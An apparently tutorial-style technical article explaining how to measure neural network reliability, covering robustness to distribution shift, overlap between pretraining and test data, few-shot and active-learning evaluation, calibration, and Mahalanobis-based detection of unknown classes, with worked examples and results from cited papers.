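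Tests for subpopulation shift instead look for groups on which a network does much worse than its average. HANS contains sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In ordinary training data, when two sentences share most of their words, one often follows from the other. HANS includes pairs for which this pattern fails, such as "The senator thanked the baker" and "The baker thanked the senator", so a network that only counts shared words will get them wrong.

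Semantically partitioned CIFAR splits the CIFAR images into groups with similar content and keeps some groups out of training. Tran and colleagues test Plex on 30 and on 100 such groups and report the accuracy at the 25th percentile, which means a quarter of the groups score lower. This test is stricter than their definition of subpopulation shift requires, because the definition covers groups that are rare in the training data, not only groups that are absent from it.

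### Three ways to score robustness

Suppose Model C classifies 70% of clean images and 56% of shifted images correctly, while Model D classifies 90% and 76% correctly, so both lose 14 points. The simplest score is accuracy on the shifted data, which favours Model D. This score also matters most to someone who has to process the shifted data, but it does not show whether Model D copes well with the shift or is just a better classifier in general.

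Dividing a model's shifted accuracy by its clean accuracy gives the share of its accuracy that it keeps, which is 0.80 for Model C and 0.84 for Model D. This ratio corrects for clean accuracy only if ordinary models keep the same share at every level of accuracy, which they often don't.

Taori and colleagues therefore define *effective robustness* as the shifted accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

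ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_clean(f))

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy that standard models with clean accuracy x usually reach. Researchers estimate it by fitting a trend to many such models. Suppose that standard models with 70% clean accuracy reach 51% on the shifted data, and those with 90% reach 78%. Model C is then 5 points above the trend and Model D is 2 points below it.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
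|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 56% | 76% |
| Shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Effective robustness | +5 points | −2 points |

The ratio is misleading here because it rises with accuracy even among standard models on the trend, from 0.73 for a model at 70% to 0.87 for one at 90%. It can also rank models differently from their raw accuracy on shifted data. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The first has the higher ratio, 0.94 against 0.84, although the second gets more of the shifted images right.

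Effective robustness also has a weakness, because it can rise while a model's accuracy falls. On a test that scores a network by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist an attacker's altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet ResNet-50 networks with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same networks without it. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy *relative robustness* and say a useful method should improve both this and effective robustness. Effective robustness therefore helps researchers study whether a training method adds anything beyond general accuracy, but it is a poor basis for choosing a network for a clinic.

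By this standard, few methods helped on natural shifts. The main exception was training on more varied data, but the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so more data alone was not enough.

### Accuracy on the line

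Effective robustness makes sense only if clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that it often does, with surprising precision. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its clean accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The probit turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, which stretches the scale near 100%. On these axes the points lay close to a straight line. The invented trend for Models C and D is such a line. A clean accuracy of 70% has a probit of 0.52, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.02, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 51%.

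The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 0.996 for ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 0.997 for CIFAR-10 models tested on a similar reproduction of CIFAR-10. It was also high for some larger changes, at 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. The same line fit networks of different designs, sizes and training times, including networks trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. It also fit much older methods, such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression. Most of a developer's choices therefore moved a model along the line, and very few raised its shifted accuracy above what the line predicts.

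Earlier theory did not predict this. It says only that the two accuracies can differ by no more than some distance between the two distributions, which leaves room for models with equal clean accuracy to do very differently after a shift. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line does appear. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution around yμ, with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ of length one predicts the sign of θ·x, so it is right with probability

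acc_clean = Φ(θ·μ / σ)

The shift multiplies the mean by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. Substituting the new values and applying the probit gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_shift) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_clean) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The product θ·Δ is therefore close to zero, and every linear classifier lies near the same line with slope α/γ.

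The model assumes two clouds of normally distributed points, which real images are not, but Miller and colleagues tested one of its predictions on CIFAR-10 images. The linear trend should break down if the shift adds equal noise in every direction to data that vary more in some directions than in others. When they added such noise to the images, R² was only 0.44. With noise that varied in the same directions as the images, it rose to 0.93.

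### Where the line fails

The most worrying exception in the 2021 study was Camelyon17, a medical dataset for training networks to detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. Its shifted test set comes from a hospital that is absent from the training data and differs mainly in how it stains and scans the tissue. Networks with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each network over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) only reduced it. A hospital choosing among these networks could learn almost nothing from their clean accuracy about how they would perform elsewhere, which is an example of what researchers call underspecification.

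Pretraining affects this linear relationship only in some tasks. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning did better on the reproduced test set than the line predicted. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, pretrained models were more accurate on both test sets but no longer exceeded the line's prediction, which is consistent with other evidence that fine-tuning can reduce robustness. On wildlife camera photographs, fine-tuned models followed a separate line with an R² of 0.881, while models trained from scratch fitted theirs more loosely, with an R² of 0.536.

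Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, fine-tuned 100 pretrained models and found that accuracy on clean data and accuracy on shifted data were strongly correlated once clean accuracy was high enough. In that range, choosing a model by its clean accuracy was nearly optimal for the shifted data. The choice of pretrained model mattered far more than the training algorithm. On OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, a ResNet-50 trained with the best algorithm reached 64.7% on unfamiliar styles, while a large pretrained Vision Transformer with ordinary training reached 87.4%.

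Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are sometimes less accurate after a distribution shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added wrong labels to a set of handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label. With few wrong labels, models that were more accurate on data like their training data were also more accurate when the link between colour and label weakened, as is usual. With many wrong labels, they were less accurate. The same reversal occurred with satellite images. It disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels, so the reversal seems to require both a misleading cue and a model that memorises wrong labels.

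Later evidence also points to misleading cues, though less directly. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data. These methods failed on subpopulation shifts in which a cue correlated strongly with the class, but not when the subpopulations were single classes from a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In the latter case, the average rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. The Gaussian model suggests a possible reason for the failures, which is that if models learn a cue that later misleads them, their weights point partly along the direction of the shift, so θ·Δ is no longer close to zero.

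Accuracy can also be the wrong quantity to plot. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tabular data, notes that shifts often come with a change in how common each class is, and that accuracy may not reflect this. It therefore also plots models by their F1 scores. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its true cases that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. The paper averages these scores across classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

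Unusual poses are a different kind of exception. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rendered 17 objects, including a fire engine and a park bench, in 27,540 images with varied rotations and backgrounds. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright. Rotation lowered the accuracy of the 38 networks tested by between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet set ranked near the bottom, and most of those trained on hundreds of millions of images did better. However, the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy, 88.55%, did not rank first, even though it was trained on 3.6 billion images. The best network was trained on 300 million images, including rotated copies, and still mistook a tank turned by 90 degrees for a shield. Robustness to rotation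 thus depended on details of training that ImageNet accuracy did not reflect.

The rendered images may exaggerate the problem. On frames from videos that people filmed while walking around real objects, the networks' accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2. However, people filming this way rarely capture unusual views, such as a chair from below.

### Retina scans from another country

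The retina test in the Plex paper shows how such exceptions can affect the choice between networks. The strongest earlier method, an ensemble of ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch, was slightly more accurate in both countries than the single network from the opening example. Tran and colleagues compared the ensemble with Plex L, their largest image network, which they had pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of web images.

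| Network | Accuracy, American scans | Accuracy, Indian scans | Negative log-likelihood, Indian scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, from scratch | 91.6% | 87.6% | 0.92 |
| Plex L, pretrained on JFT | 90.0% | 88.8% | 0.45 |
| Network of the same size without the Plex modifications, pretrained on JFT | 88.7% | 85.5% | 0.49 |

The ensemble scores 1.6 points higher than Plex L on American scans but 1.2 points lower on Indian scans. No rising line can pass through both networks' results, so a developer who had only American scans would have picked the wrong network for India. Plex L also keeps more of its clean accuracy, with a ratio of 0.99 against 0.96 for the ensemble. The table is not enough to calculate effective robustness, which requires a trend fitted to many standard networks.

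Pretraining alone does not explain the better accuracy, because the pretrained network without the Plex modifications was less accurate than the ensemble in both countries. Its log-likelihood on the Indian scans was far better, though, so in this comparison pretraining seems to have improved the probabilities more than the diagnoses. When both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the unmodified network reached 87.2% accuracy in India and Plex L reached 88.4%, so the modifications helped there too, but by less.

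Accuracy also doesn't measure how well the ensemble ranked patients. Its AUROC for telling diseased from healthy retinas was higher on the Indian scans (94.1%) than on the American ones (92.5%). It still ranked patients well, so its lost accuracy may have had more to do with the threshold it used to classify a retina as diseased.

### When the pretraining data resemble the test

ImageNet-R is a hard test for a network trained on ImageNet because ImageNet contains very few drawings. But a network pretrained on images from the web, which contains millions of drawings, may have seen many drawings of the objects in the test. A high score could then reflect memory or familiarity more than an ability to cope with a new style. For this reason, Naganuma and colleagues excluded models pretrained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, from their main comparison.

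*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) measured the overlap between training and test images and then removed it. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP was more accurate on the duplicated sketches, classifying about 69% of them correctly, compared with only 35% of those with no close match in its training data.

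For each test sketch, they then removed every LAION image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet training image did. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images. They retrained CLIP on the rest, and its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same clean accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP kept an effective robustness of about 30 points, and the removed images explained only a small part of its advantage.

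However, the experiment removed only sketches that resembled a test sketch of the same object, such as a dog, and CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general from the many that remained. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, addressed this by removing the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, and applied these classifiers to the full collection. At least 7.9% of the images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. The 2023 study had made one of its training sets by removing lookalikes for six test sets at once, and at least 6.4% of the images in that set were still renditions.

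CLIP models trained only on the 57 million images that the classifier marked as photographs did noticeably worse on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training gives an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation. Together, the two experiments show that CLIP does not need to have seen a near copy of a particular sketch, but that much of its success depends on having seen sketches. The later study also found that some standard tests contain images from the wrong domain. Such images, including ordinary photographs, make up at least 5% of ImageNet-R and probably inflate scores.

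Whether this overlap matters depends on the purpose of the test. A good score on sketches is enough for someone who wants to sort sketches, regardless of how the network achieved it, but it doesn't show how the network will handle kinds of images that are rare on the web. For many tests, it is unclear how to remove the overlap completely. The images in ImageNet-A, for example, share no style that a classifier could pick out. Outside researchers also cannot check the overlap for networks that Google pretrained on JFT, because that dataset is not public. The retina comparison is less affected by this problem because retina scans look so unlike web images.

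## How do we measure learning from a few examples?

A clinic whose network does badly on scans from a new camera can label some of those scans and train the network further. Tests of adaptation measure how well a network performs after further training on a given number of labeled examples.

### The k-shot protocol

In a k-shot test, researchers give a pretrained network k labelled examples of each class and measure its accuracy on other images of the same classes. A common version uses many small tasks. For each task, a program draws a few classes from a dataset, then k training images per class (the support set) and some test images per class (the query set). A task with five classes, and five training and 15 test images per class, uses 100 images. Tran and colleagues instead test on all the classes of a dataset, so a 5-shot test on ImageNet's 1,000 classes uses 5,000 labelled training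 images.

By default, Tran and colleagues train a linear probe, a logistic regression on the features from the last layer before the class scores. Many researchers fit a linear regression instead, but logistic regression gives the probabilities needed to measure uncertainty. An even simpler method, the nearest class centroid, averages the features of each class's examples and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. At the other extreme, full training adjusts every weight in the network.

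Meta-learning, an earlier approach, trains a network on thousands of small tasks like those in the test, so that it learns well from a support set. Some versions learn features in which the class averages lie far apart, and others learn starting weights from which a few training steps are enough to learn a new task. Early benchmarks took the training and test classes from the same dataset. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith et al., 2024) describes a later move towards networks pretrained on large general datasets and tested on quite different images.

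Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. Tran and colleagues did not test adaptation on text because researchers had not yet studied it for T5, their text network.

The number of shots can understate how many labels a method needs. In *From Text Decisions to Pixels*, Zhou, Yang and Zhao (2026) adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that takes images and text, to recognise pet breeds, everyday objects and types of land in satellite images. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here 7.4 million in a model of 2.2 billion. Their "16-shot" version trained on 16 images per class, but they used another 12 per class to choose among saved versions of the model and 12 more to fit a temperature. In total they used 40 labels per class, which the paper discloses.

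### Variation between draws

A 5-shot result depends on which five examples the network gets. If all five photographs of terriers happen to show grass, a classifier may learn to recognise grass. Researchers therefore average the accuracy over T tasks, often 600, and report a 95% confidence interval:

mean accuracy ± 1.96 × σ / √T

Here σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between tasks. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but most studies let the same image appear in many tasks. The texture test set in Lafargue and colleagues' study has only 840 images, so 600 tasks of 100 images each would use each image about 71 times on average.

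To see how much this matters, Lafargue and colleagues repeated the evaluation with each image appearing in at most one task, which allowed only about eight tasks on the texture set. The accuracy of a linear probe on CLIP features went from 79.6% ± 0.5 to 84.0% ± 4.5. The narrow interval accounts only for the choice of tasks from these 840 images, while the wide one also accounts for the choice of images. A developer who wants to know how well a method will do on new textures needs the wide interval. The problem disappears for very large datasets. On a set of 7.7 million drawings, using each image once allowed so many tasks that the interval was narrower than with 600 tasks.

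Wide intervals make it hard to tell methods apart, but researchers can recover much of the lost precision by testing both methods on the same tasks. A task that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, so the difference in accuracy varies less than the accuracies themselves:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

On a set of traffic signs, the accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. If both vary equally, pairing their accuracies by task reduces the standard error of the difference by 43%. Across 135 comparisons, pairing raised the number with a clear winner from 57 to 94. In 5-shot tests, using about five queries per class instead of the usual 15 gave the narrowest confidence intervals, because smaller tasks leave enough images for more of them.

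In one comparison on the traffic signs, fine-tuning a network called DINO beat nearest centroids on CLIP features when images could reappear, but lost in the paired test without reuse. Lafargue and colleagues take this to mean that one method can beat another on a dataset and still lose to it on the wider distribution the dataset came from. However, average accuracies on this set also fell by 6 to 9 points without reuse, far more than the intervals can explain. The two procedures may have drawn different mixtures of classes, which could account for some of the reversal.

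Readers should therefore check what a "±" refers to. Zhou and colleagues report 92.40% ± 0.26 on pet breeds with 64 examples per class, where the ± is the standard deviation over three training runs on the same examples. As they acknowledge, this does not measure how much the result would change with a different 64 photographs per class.

### Results that change with the number of examples

Two of Tran and colleagues' findings suggest that a single averaged score for adaptation can mislead.

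Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were consistently more accurate in the few-shot tests, averaged over nine datasets, than networks pretrained on JFT, which is about ten times larger. After fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, the networks pretrained on JFT were better. Tran and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-21K is closer to the nine test datasets, which include birds, cars, pets and ImageNet itself. A classifier trained on few labels has to rely on distinctions that the network has already learned, and ImageNet-21K would supply more of the right ones. Fine-tuning on over a million labels can teach the network the missing distinctions, and the broader features from JFT then become more useful.

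A few-shot score partly measures how closely the pretraining data resemble the test data, as CLIP's scores on sketches do. A developer who chose a network by its few-shot score and then fine-tuned it on a large dataset could therefore end up with one that performs worse after fine-tuning. The amount of pretraining data also matters, even when the type of data stays the same. Pretraining on 4 billion JFT images gave a 10-shot accuracy of 74.6% on ImageNet, compared with 73.0% for 300 million.

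The training method also matters. On ImageNet, the linear probe beat full training at 1-shot, but full training was 2 to 3 points more accurate from 5-shot upwards. The largest Plex image network has about 325 million weights, and adjusting them all to fit one image per class can easily cause overfitting. A probe trains far fewer weights and leaves the network's features unchanged.

The switch at five examples is not a general rule. Lafargue and colleagues compared fine-tuning with classifiers that take less compute to train, using the same features, in 36 cases, all 5-shot. Fine-tuning was significantly better in 4 and significantly worse in 14. With DINOv2, a stronger feature network, fine-tuning was still significantly less accurate than logistic regression on seven of nine datasets at 10-shot. Lafargue and colleagues caution that fine-tuning is sensitive to settings such as the learning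 rate. Another likely reason for the disagreement is the number of classes. A 5-shot task with five classes provides only 25 training images, while 5-shot ImageNet provides 5,000.

The value of extra labels also varies between datasets. When Zhou and colleagues went from 16 to 64 examples per class, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 89.7% on satellite images, but only from 96.8% to 97.0% on CIFAR-10. These are single runs, but the difference between the datasets is large. The untrained model already recognised 96% of the CIFAR-10 images and only half of the satellite images, so it had little room to improve on CIFAR-10. A curve for each dataset, showing accuracy at several values of k, would be more useful to a developer than an average over all the datasets.

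### Choosing which examples to label

In the k-shot tests, chance decides which examples get labels. *Active learning* uses the network's own predictions to choose them. Tran and colleagues start with two labelled images per class on average and a large pool of unlabelled ones, then repeat four steps:

1. They fine-tune the network on all the images labelled so far.
2. The network predicts a distribution p(y|x) for every image in the pool.
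3. A program scores each prediction and selects the images that seem most informative.
4. The selected images receive labels and move from the pool to the training set.

For CIFAR-10, the experiment starts with 20 labels and adds five per round, up to 200. The images already have labels in the dataset, so the experiment only has to reveal them.

*Margin sampling* scores each image by the gap between its two highest probabilities and selects the images with the smallest gaps to label. Suppose the pool contains three images and we can label only one.

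| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

Margin sampling selects image A, because the network gives cat and dog nearly equal probabilities and a label would show which is correct. Choosing the image with the lowest confidence or the highest entropy would select image B instead. None of these rules would select image C, even if the network were wrong about it, so images that the network misclassifies with high confidence can stay in the pool for a long time. Margin sampling can also waste labels on images that are ambiguous even to people. A photo of a dog that could be a Shih Tzu or a Lhasa Apso will have a small margin however much the network learns.

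To measure the benefit, Tran and colleagues compared margin sampling with random choice. They took the best accuracy that random choice reached and counted how many labels margin sampling needed to match it. With networks pretrained on JFT, the savings were as follows:

| Dataset | Fewer labels than random choice |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.6% |
| ImageNet | 35.9% |
| Places365 | 10.3% |

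A saving of 37.5% means using 125 labels instead of the 200 that random choice would need. Without pretraining, margin sampling did no better than random choice. This may be because a network that misclassifies most images is also a poor guide to which labels would help it most. Active learning thus depends on how good the network's probabilities are early on, when it has seen the fewest examples.

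The percentage saved does not show which network is most accurate. The saving was smaller, roughly 20%, for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but these networks did better in active learning on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than those pretrained on JFT. The JFT networks did better on Places365, which does not closely resemble either pretraining set. A network that is accurate from the start can gain little from choosing carefully which examples to label, so a fair report needs both the accuracy curve and the comparison with random choice.

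### Confidence after five examples

A classifier trained on five examples per class should usually be less confident than one trained on 5,000, because many rules fit so few examples but disagree about new images. This means its model uncertainty is high. It is also less accurate, so the same confidence would be less justified.

Ordinary training does not guarantee this caution. The largest Plex image network represents each image with 1,024 features. A linear probe trained on those features with 50 labelled images can almost always classify all 50 correctly. Multiplying the probe's weights by ten leaves every answer the same but pushes its confidence on the training images towards 100%, which improves the training log-likelihood. Developers counter this by penalising large weights, but they need labelled examples to choose the penalty's strength and to fit a temperature. Holding back examples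 for these purposes leaves fewer for training.

Tran and colleagues measured few-shot calibration on nine datasets, using ECE and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. The results were similar for all the modifications they tried, and neither a larger network nor a larger pretraining set made a clear difference. They conclude that few-shot calibration remains hard. ImageNet-21K pretraining and BatchEnsemble, an efficient form of ensemble whose members share most of their weights, each improved open-set recognition, but they tested open-set recognition on only two pairs of datasets.

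Zhou and colleagues' 2026 results show how much calibration depends on where the test images come from. One 64-shot run lowered the ECE on pet breeds from 0.137 to 0.029. When the same kind of adapted model classified textures, for which it had received no labels, its accuracy rose from 45.85% to 58.28%, but its average ECE also rose slightly, from 0.191 to 0.204. Its negative log-likelihood fell from 2.70 to 1.93, so its probabilities improved overall even though its confidence and accuracy were no closer together.

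Temperature scaling with 12 labels per class was unreliable. It halved the adapted model's ECE on pet breeds to 0.014 but raised it on satellite images from 0.017 to 0.022. A linear probe on DINOv2 features had an ECE of 0.006 on pet breeds before scaling and 0.010 after. Few-shot models can therefore be well calibrated, at least with 64 examples per class and familiar kinds of image.

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with CLIP. Prompt tuning replaces the fixed wording of CLIP's class descriptions with adjustable numbers and trains them on a few images, 16 per class in this paper. On classes left out of the tuning, two common methods, CoOp and MaPLe, were more accurate than the original CLIP but often severely overconfident, with ECEs of 12.45% and 5.76%. The paper's own method lowered the calibration error without losing accuracy,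 so learning from few examples does not have to make a model this overconfident.

A developer can also give up on exact probabilities and have the network output a *prediction set*, a list of classes that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability. In conformal prediction, the usual method, the developer holds back n labelled examples and computes a score for each, such as one minus the probability the network gave to the right class. The largest of these scores becomes the threshold. For a new image, the set includes every class whose score does not exceed it. If the new image comes from the same source as the n examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so

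P(set contains the right answer) ≥ n / (n + 1)

Five held-back examples guarantee 83% coverage, and a 90% guarantee takes at least nine. With fewer than nine, only a set that lists every class is sure to reach 90%. The guarantee is also an average over possible draws of the held-back examples. With five examples, the true coverage falls below 63% in about one draw in ten, since 0.63⁵ is about 0.1. Prediction sets and k-shot accuracy therefore share a problem, which is that a small sample may be unrepresentative.

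### Detecting unknown classes without training

To compute the feature distance that they use for open-set recognition without fine-tuning, Tran and colleagues pass the images of the known classes through the pretrained network and describe each class k by the average of its features, μ_k. A single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how the features vary around these averages. The *Mahalanobis distance* score of a new image with features z is its squared distance to the nearest class:

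MD(z) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the features normally vary a lot. Tran and colleagues call this "zero-shot" recognition, but they still need labelled images of the known classes to compute the averages.

An irrelevant feature can make the distance large. Suppose the network has two features, each with a variance of 1 within a class. The first averages −3 for cats and +3 for dogs, and the second measures brightness and averages 0 for both. A dog photographed in very unusual light, at (3, 4), has a distance of 4² = 16. An unknown animal halfway between cat and dog in normal light, at (0, 0), has a distance of 3² = 9, so the dog looks stranger than the unknown animal.

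The *relative Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the known images together:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

If cats and dogs are equally common, the first feature has a variance of 10 over all the images, and brightness still has a variance of 1. For the dog, MD₀ is 9/10 + 16 = 16.9, so its relative distance is −0.9. For the unknown animal, MD₀ is zero and the relative distance stays at 9. The effect of the light cancels out, so the unknown animal now has the higher score.

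The AUROCs for the largest Plex image network show a similar benefit. The table also gives the result of fine-tuning the network and scoring each image by one minus the network's confidence.

| Score and pretraining data | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-100 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, JFT | 0.717 | 0.586 | 0.716 | 0.690 |
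| Relative Mahalanobis, JFT | 0.967 | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.821 |
| Mahalanobis, ImageNet-21K | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.864 | 0.902 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, ImageNet-21K | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.915 |
| One minus confidence after fine-tuning, JFT | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.988 | 0.954 |

The relative distance did better than the raw distance in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin. The exception was CIFAR-100 against house numbers with ImageNet-21K pretraining, where the raw distance also did better than the fine-tuned network's confidence. In the other three columns, fine-tuning gave the best result, so labels for the task still helped.

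The correction matters less once the network has learned the task. After fine-tuning, the raw distance scored 0.984 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and the relative distance scored 0.980, both better than confidence at 0.954. Tran and colleagues recommend Mahalanobis scores where computing time allows, but that time grows with the number of classes. They did not run the method on ImageNet, where each new image would need 1,000 distances.

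## Does meeting one requirement guarantee another?

Networks that do well on one test of reliability often do well on others, but this correlation among existing networks may not hold for a new one. A guarantee would have to follow from the definitions of the requirements, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out. A few theorems derive part of one requirement from another, under assumptions that a developer would have to check.

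### Right on average, wrong for each camera

Suppose a network diagnoses retina scans from an old camera and a new one, in equal numbers, and gives every diagnosis a confidence of 0.80. It is right on 65% of the scans from the old camera and 95% of those from the new one. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero, although its confidence is 15 points off for each camera. If π is the share of scans from the old camera, then

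accuracy = 0.65π + 0.95(1 − π) = 0.95 − 0.30π

This equals 0.80 only when π is one half. At a clinic where 90% of scans come from the old camera, accuracy is 68% and the ECE is 0.12, even though the network performs as before on each camera.

Here only the proportions changed. Calibration on the original data does not constrain a model's confidence on kinds of input that never occur in that data. A developer could make a photograph classifier label every drawing "teapot" with 99% confidence without changing any of its scores on photographs.

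In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found that a program that estimates whether a language model's answer is correct gave estimates that were too high for some answers and too low for others. For computer-security answers with an estimated 70–80% chance of being right, the mean estimate was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the language model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest, even though the mean estimates for the two groups were almost the same. The less accurate group therefore made up about 39% of the answers. If its share rose to 80% and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall to about 58%.

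Robust accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten, as with the few-shot probe, pushes its confidence towards 100% without changing its accuracy on any dataset, shifted or not. This counterexample applies only when robustness is measured by accuracy. Tran and colleagues also measure it by log-likelihood, which the multiplication would usually make worse.

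### Calibration in many domains at once

Requiring the network to be calibrated on each camera separately could solve the camera problem. The network would then also be calibrated on every mixture of images from the two cameras, because its accuracy at each confidence level would be an average of two accuracies that both match that confidence.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, asked whether this protection can extend to data sources that are absent from training. They call each source, such as a hospital, a domain. A classifier f that outputs the probability of illness is calibrated across the training domains if, for every domain e and every probability α that it outputs there,

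P(Y = 1 | f(X) = α, domain = e) = α

Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every training domain is also invariant across those domains, meaning that a given prediction corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in each. For example, if a classifier is calibrated in two hospitals, 90% of patients with a predicted probability of illness of 0.9 are ill in each. If instead 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, the classifier may be relying on something whose link to the illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

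The analysis of unseen domains assumes a simple model of the data. Illness is equally common in every domain, and the features of ill and healthy patients follow normal distributions. Some features behave the same way in every domain, while the misleading ones vary. The classifier is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of the features.

The case of one misleading feature shows how the proof can work. In domain i, let μ_i be the difference between that feature's averages for ill and healthy patients, let σ_i² be its variance, and let w be its weight in the classifier. The other features contribute a difference M and a variance V to the score, the same in every domain. The log-odds of illness then rise with the score at the rate

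(M + wμ_i) / (V + w²σ_i²)

Calibration in every domain requires this rate to equal the same number c each time. If w is not zero, rearranging gives

μ_i = cwσ_i² + (cV − M)/w

so the points (σ_i², μ_i) must all lie on one straight line. Two domains with different variances always satisfy this, but a third does so only by coincidence. With three domains in general position, a calibrated classifier must therefore ignore the misleading feature, and it is then calibrated in every other domain of this kind too. For d misleading features, the theorem needs more than 2d domains.

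A classifier with 500 misleading features would need data from over 1,000 hospitals. Real networks are also not linear, and their features are not always normally distributed. If illness is equally common in every hospital, a classifier that always predicts the average rate, like Model A, is calibrated in all of them but cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Wald and colleagues therefore combine their calibration penalty with an ordinary training loss.

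Wald and colleagues also prove a version for regression that rules out such empty solutions. It assumes that causes of the outcome, such as smoking, vary in how common they are between domains but keep the same effect. With enough domains, a calibrated regression must give these causes their correct weights and give the misleading features zero weight. In experiments on four datasets with real-world shifts, they report that training or adjusting networks for calibration across domains significantly improved performance on unseen domains. Calibration across domains therefore seems to help even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold, though the theorem no longer guarantees it.

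### Multicalibration and changing populations

A developer with data from only one source can still require a model to be calibrated within many, possibly overlapping, groups in that data. This method, called *multicalibration*, comes from fairness research. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed that it also helps keep estimates accurate under some changes in population.

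They use a weak form of the condition. Let p(X) be a predicted probability for an outcome Y, and let C be a collection of functions that weight the cases in the source data in different ways. The predictor is multicalibrated, up to an error α, if every function c in C satisfies

|E_source[c(X)(Y − p(X))]| ≤ α

Now suppose that the population changes but the probability of Y for any given input does not, as in covariate shift. Let r(x) be the ratio of how common an input is in the target population to how common it is in the source. The average error in the target is then a weighted average over the source:

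E_target[Y − p(X)] = E_source[r(X)(Y − p(X))]

If r is in C, the right-hand side is at most α in absolute value, so the average prediction is nearly correct in a population the developer has never seen. Otherwise, the bound grows with the distance between r and the nearest function in C.

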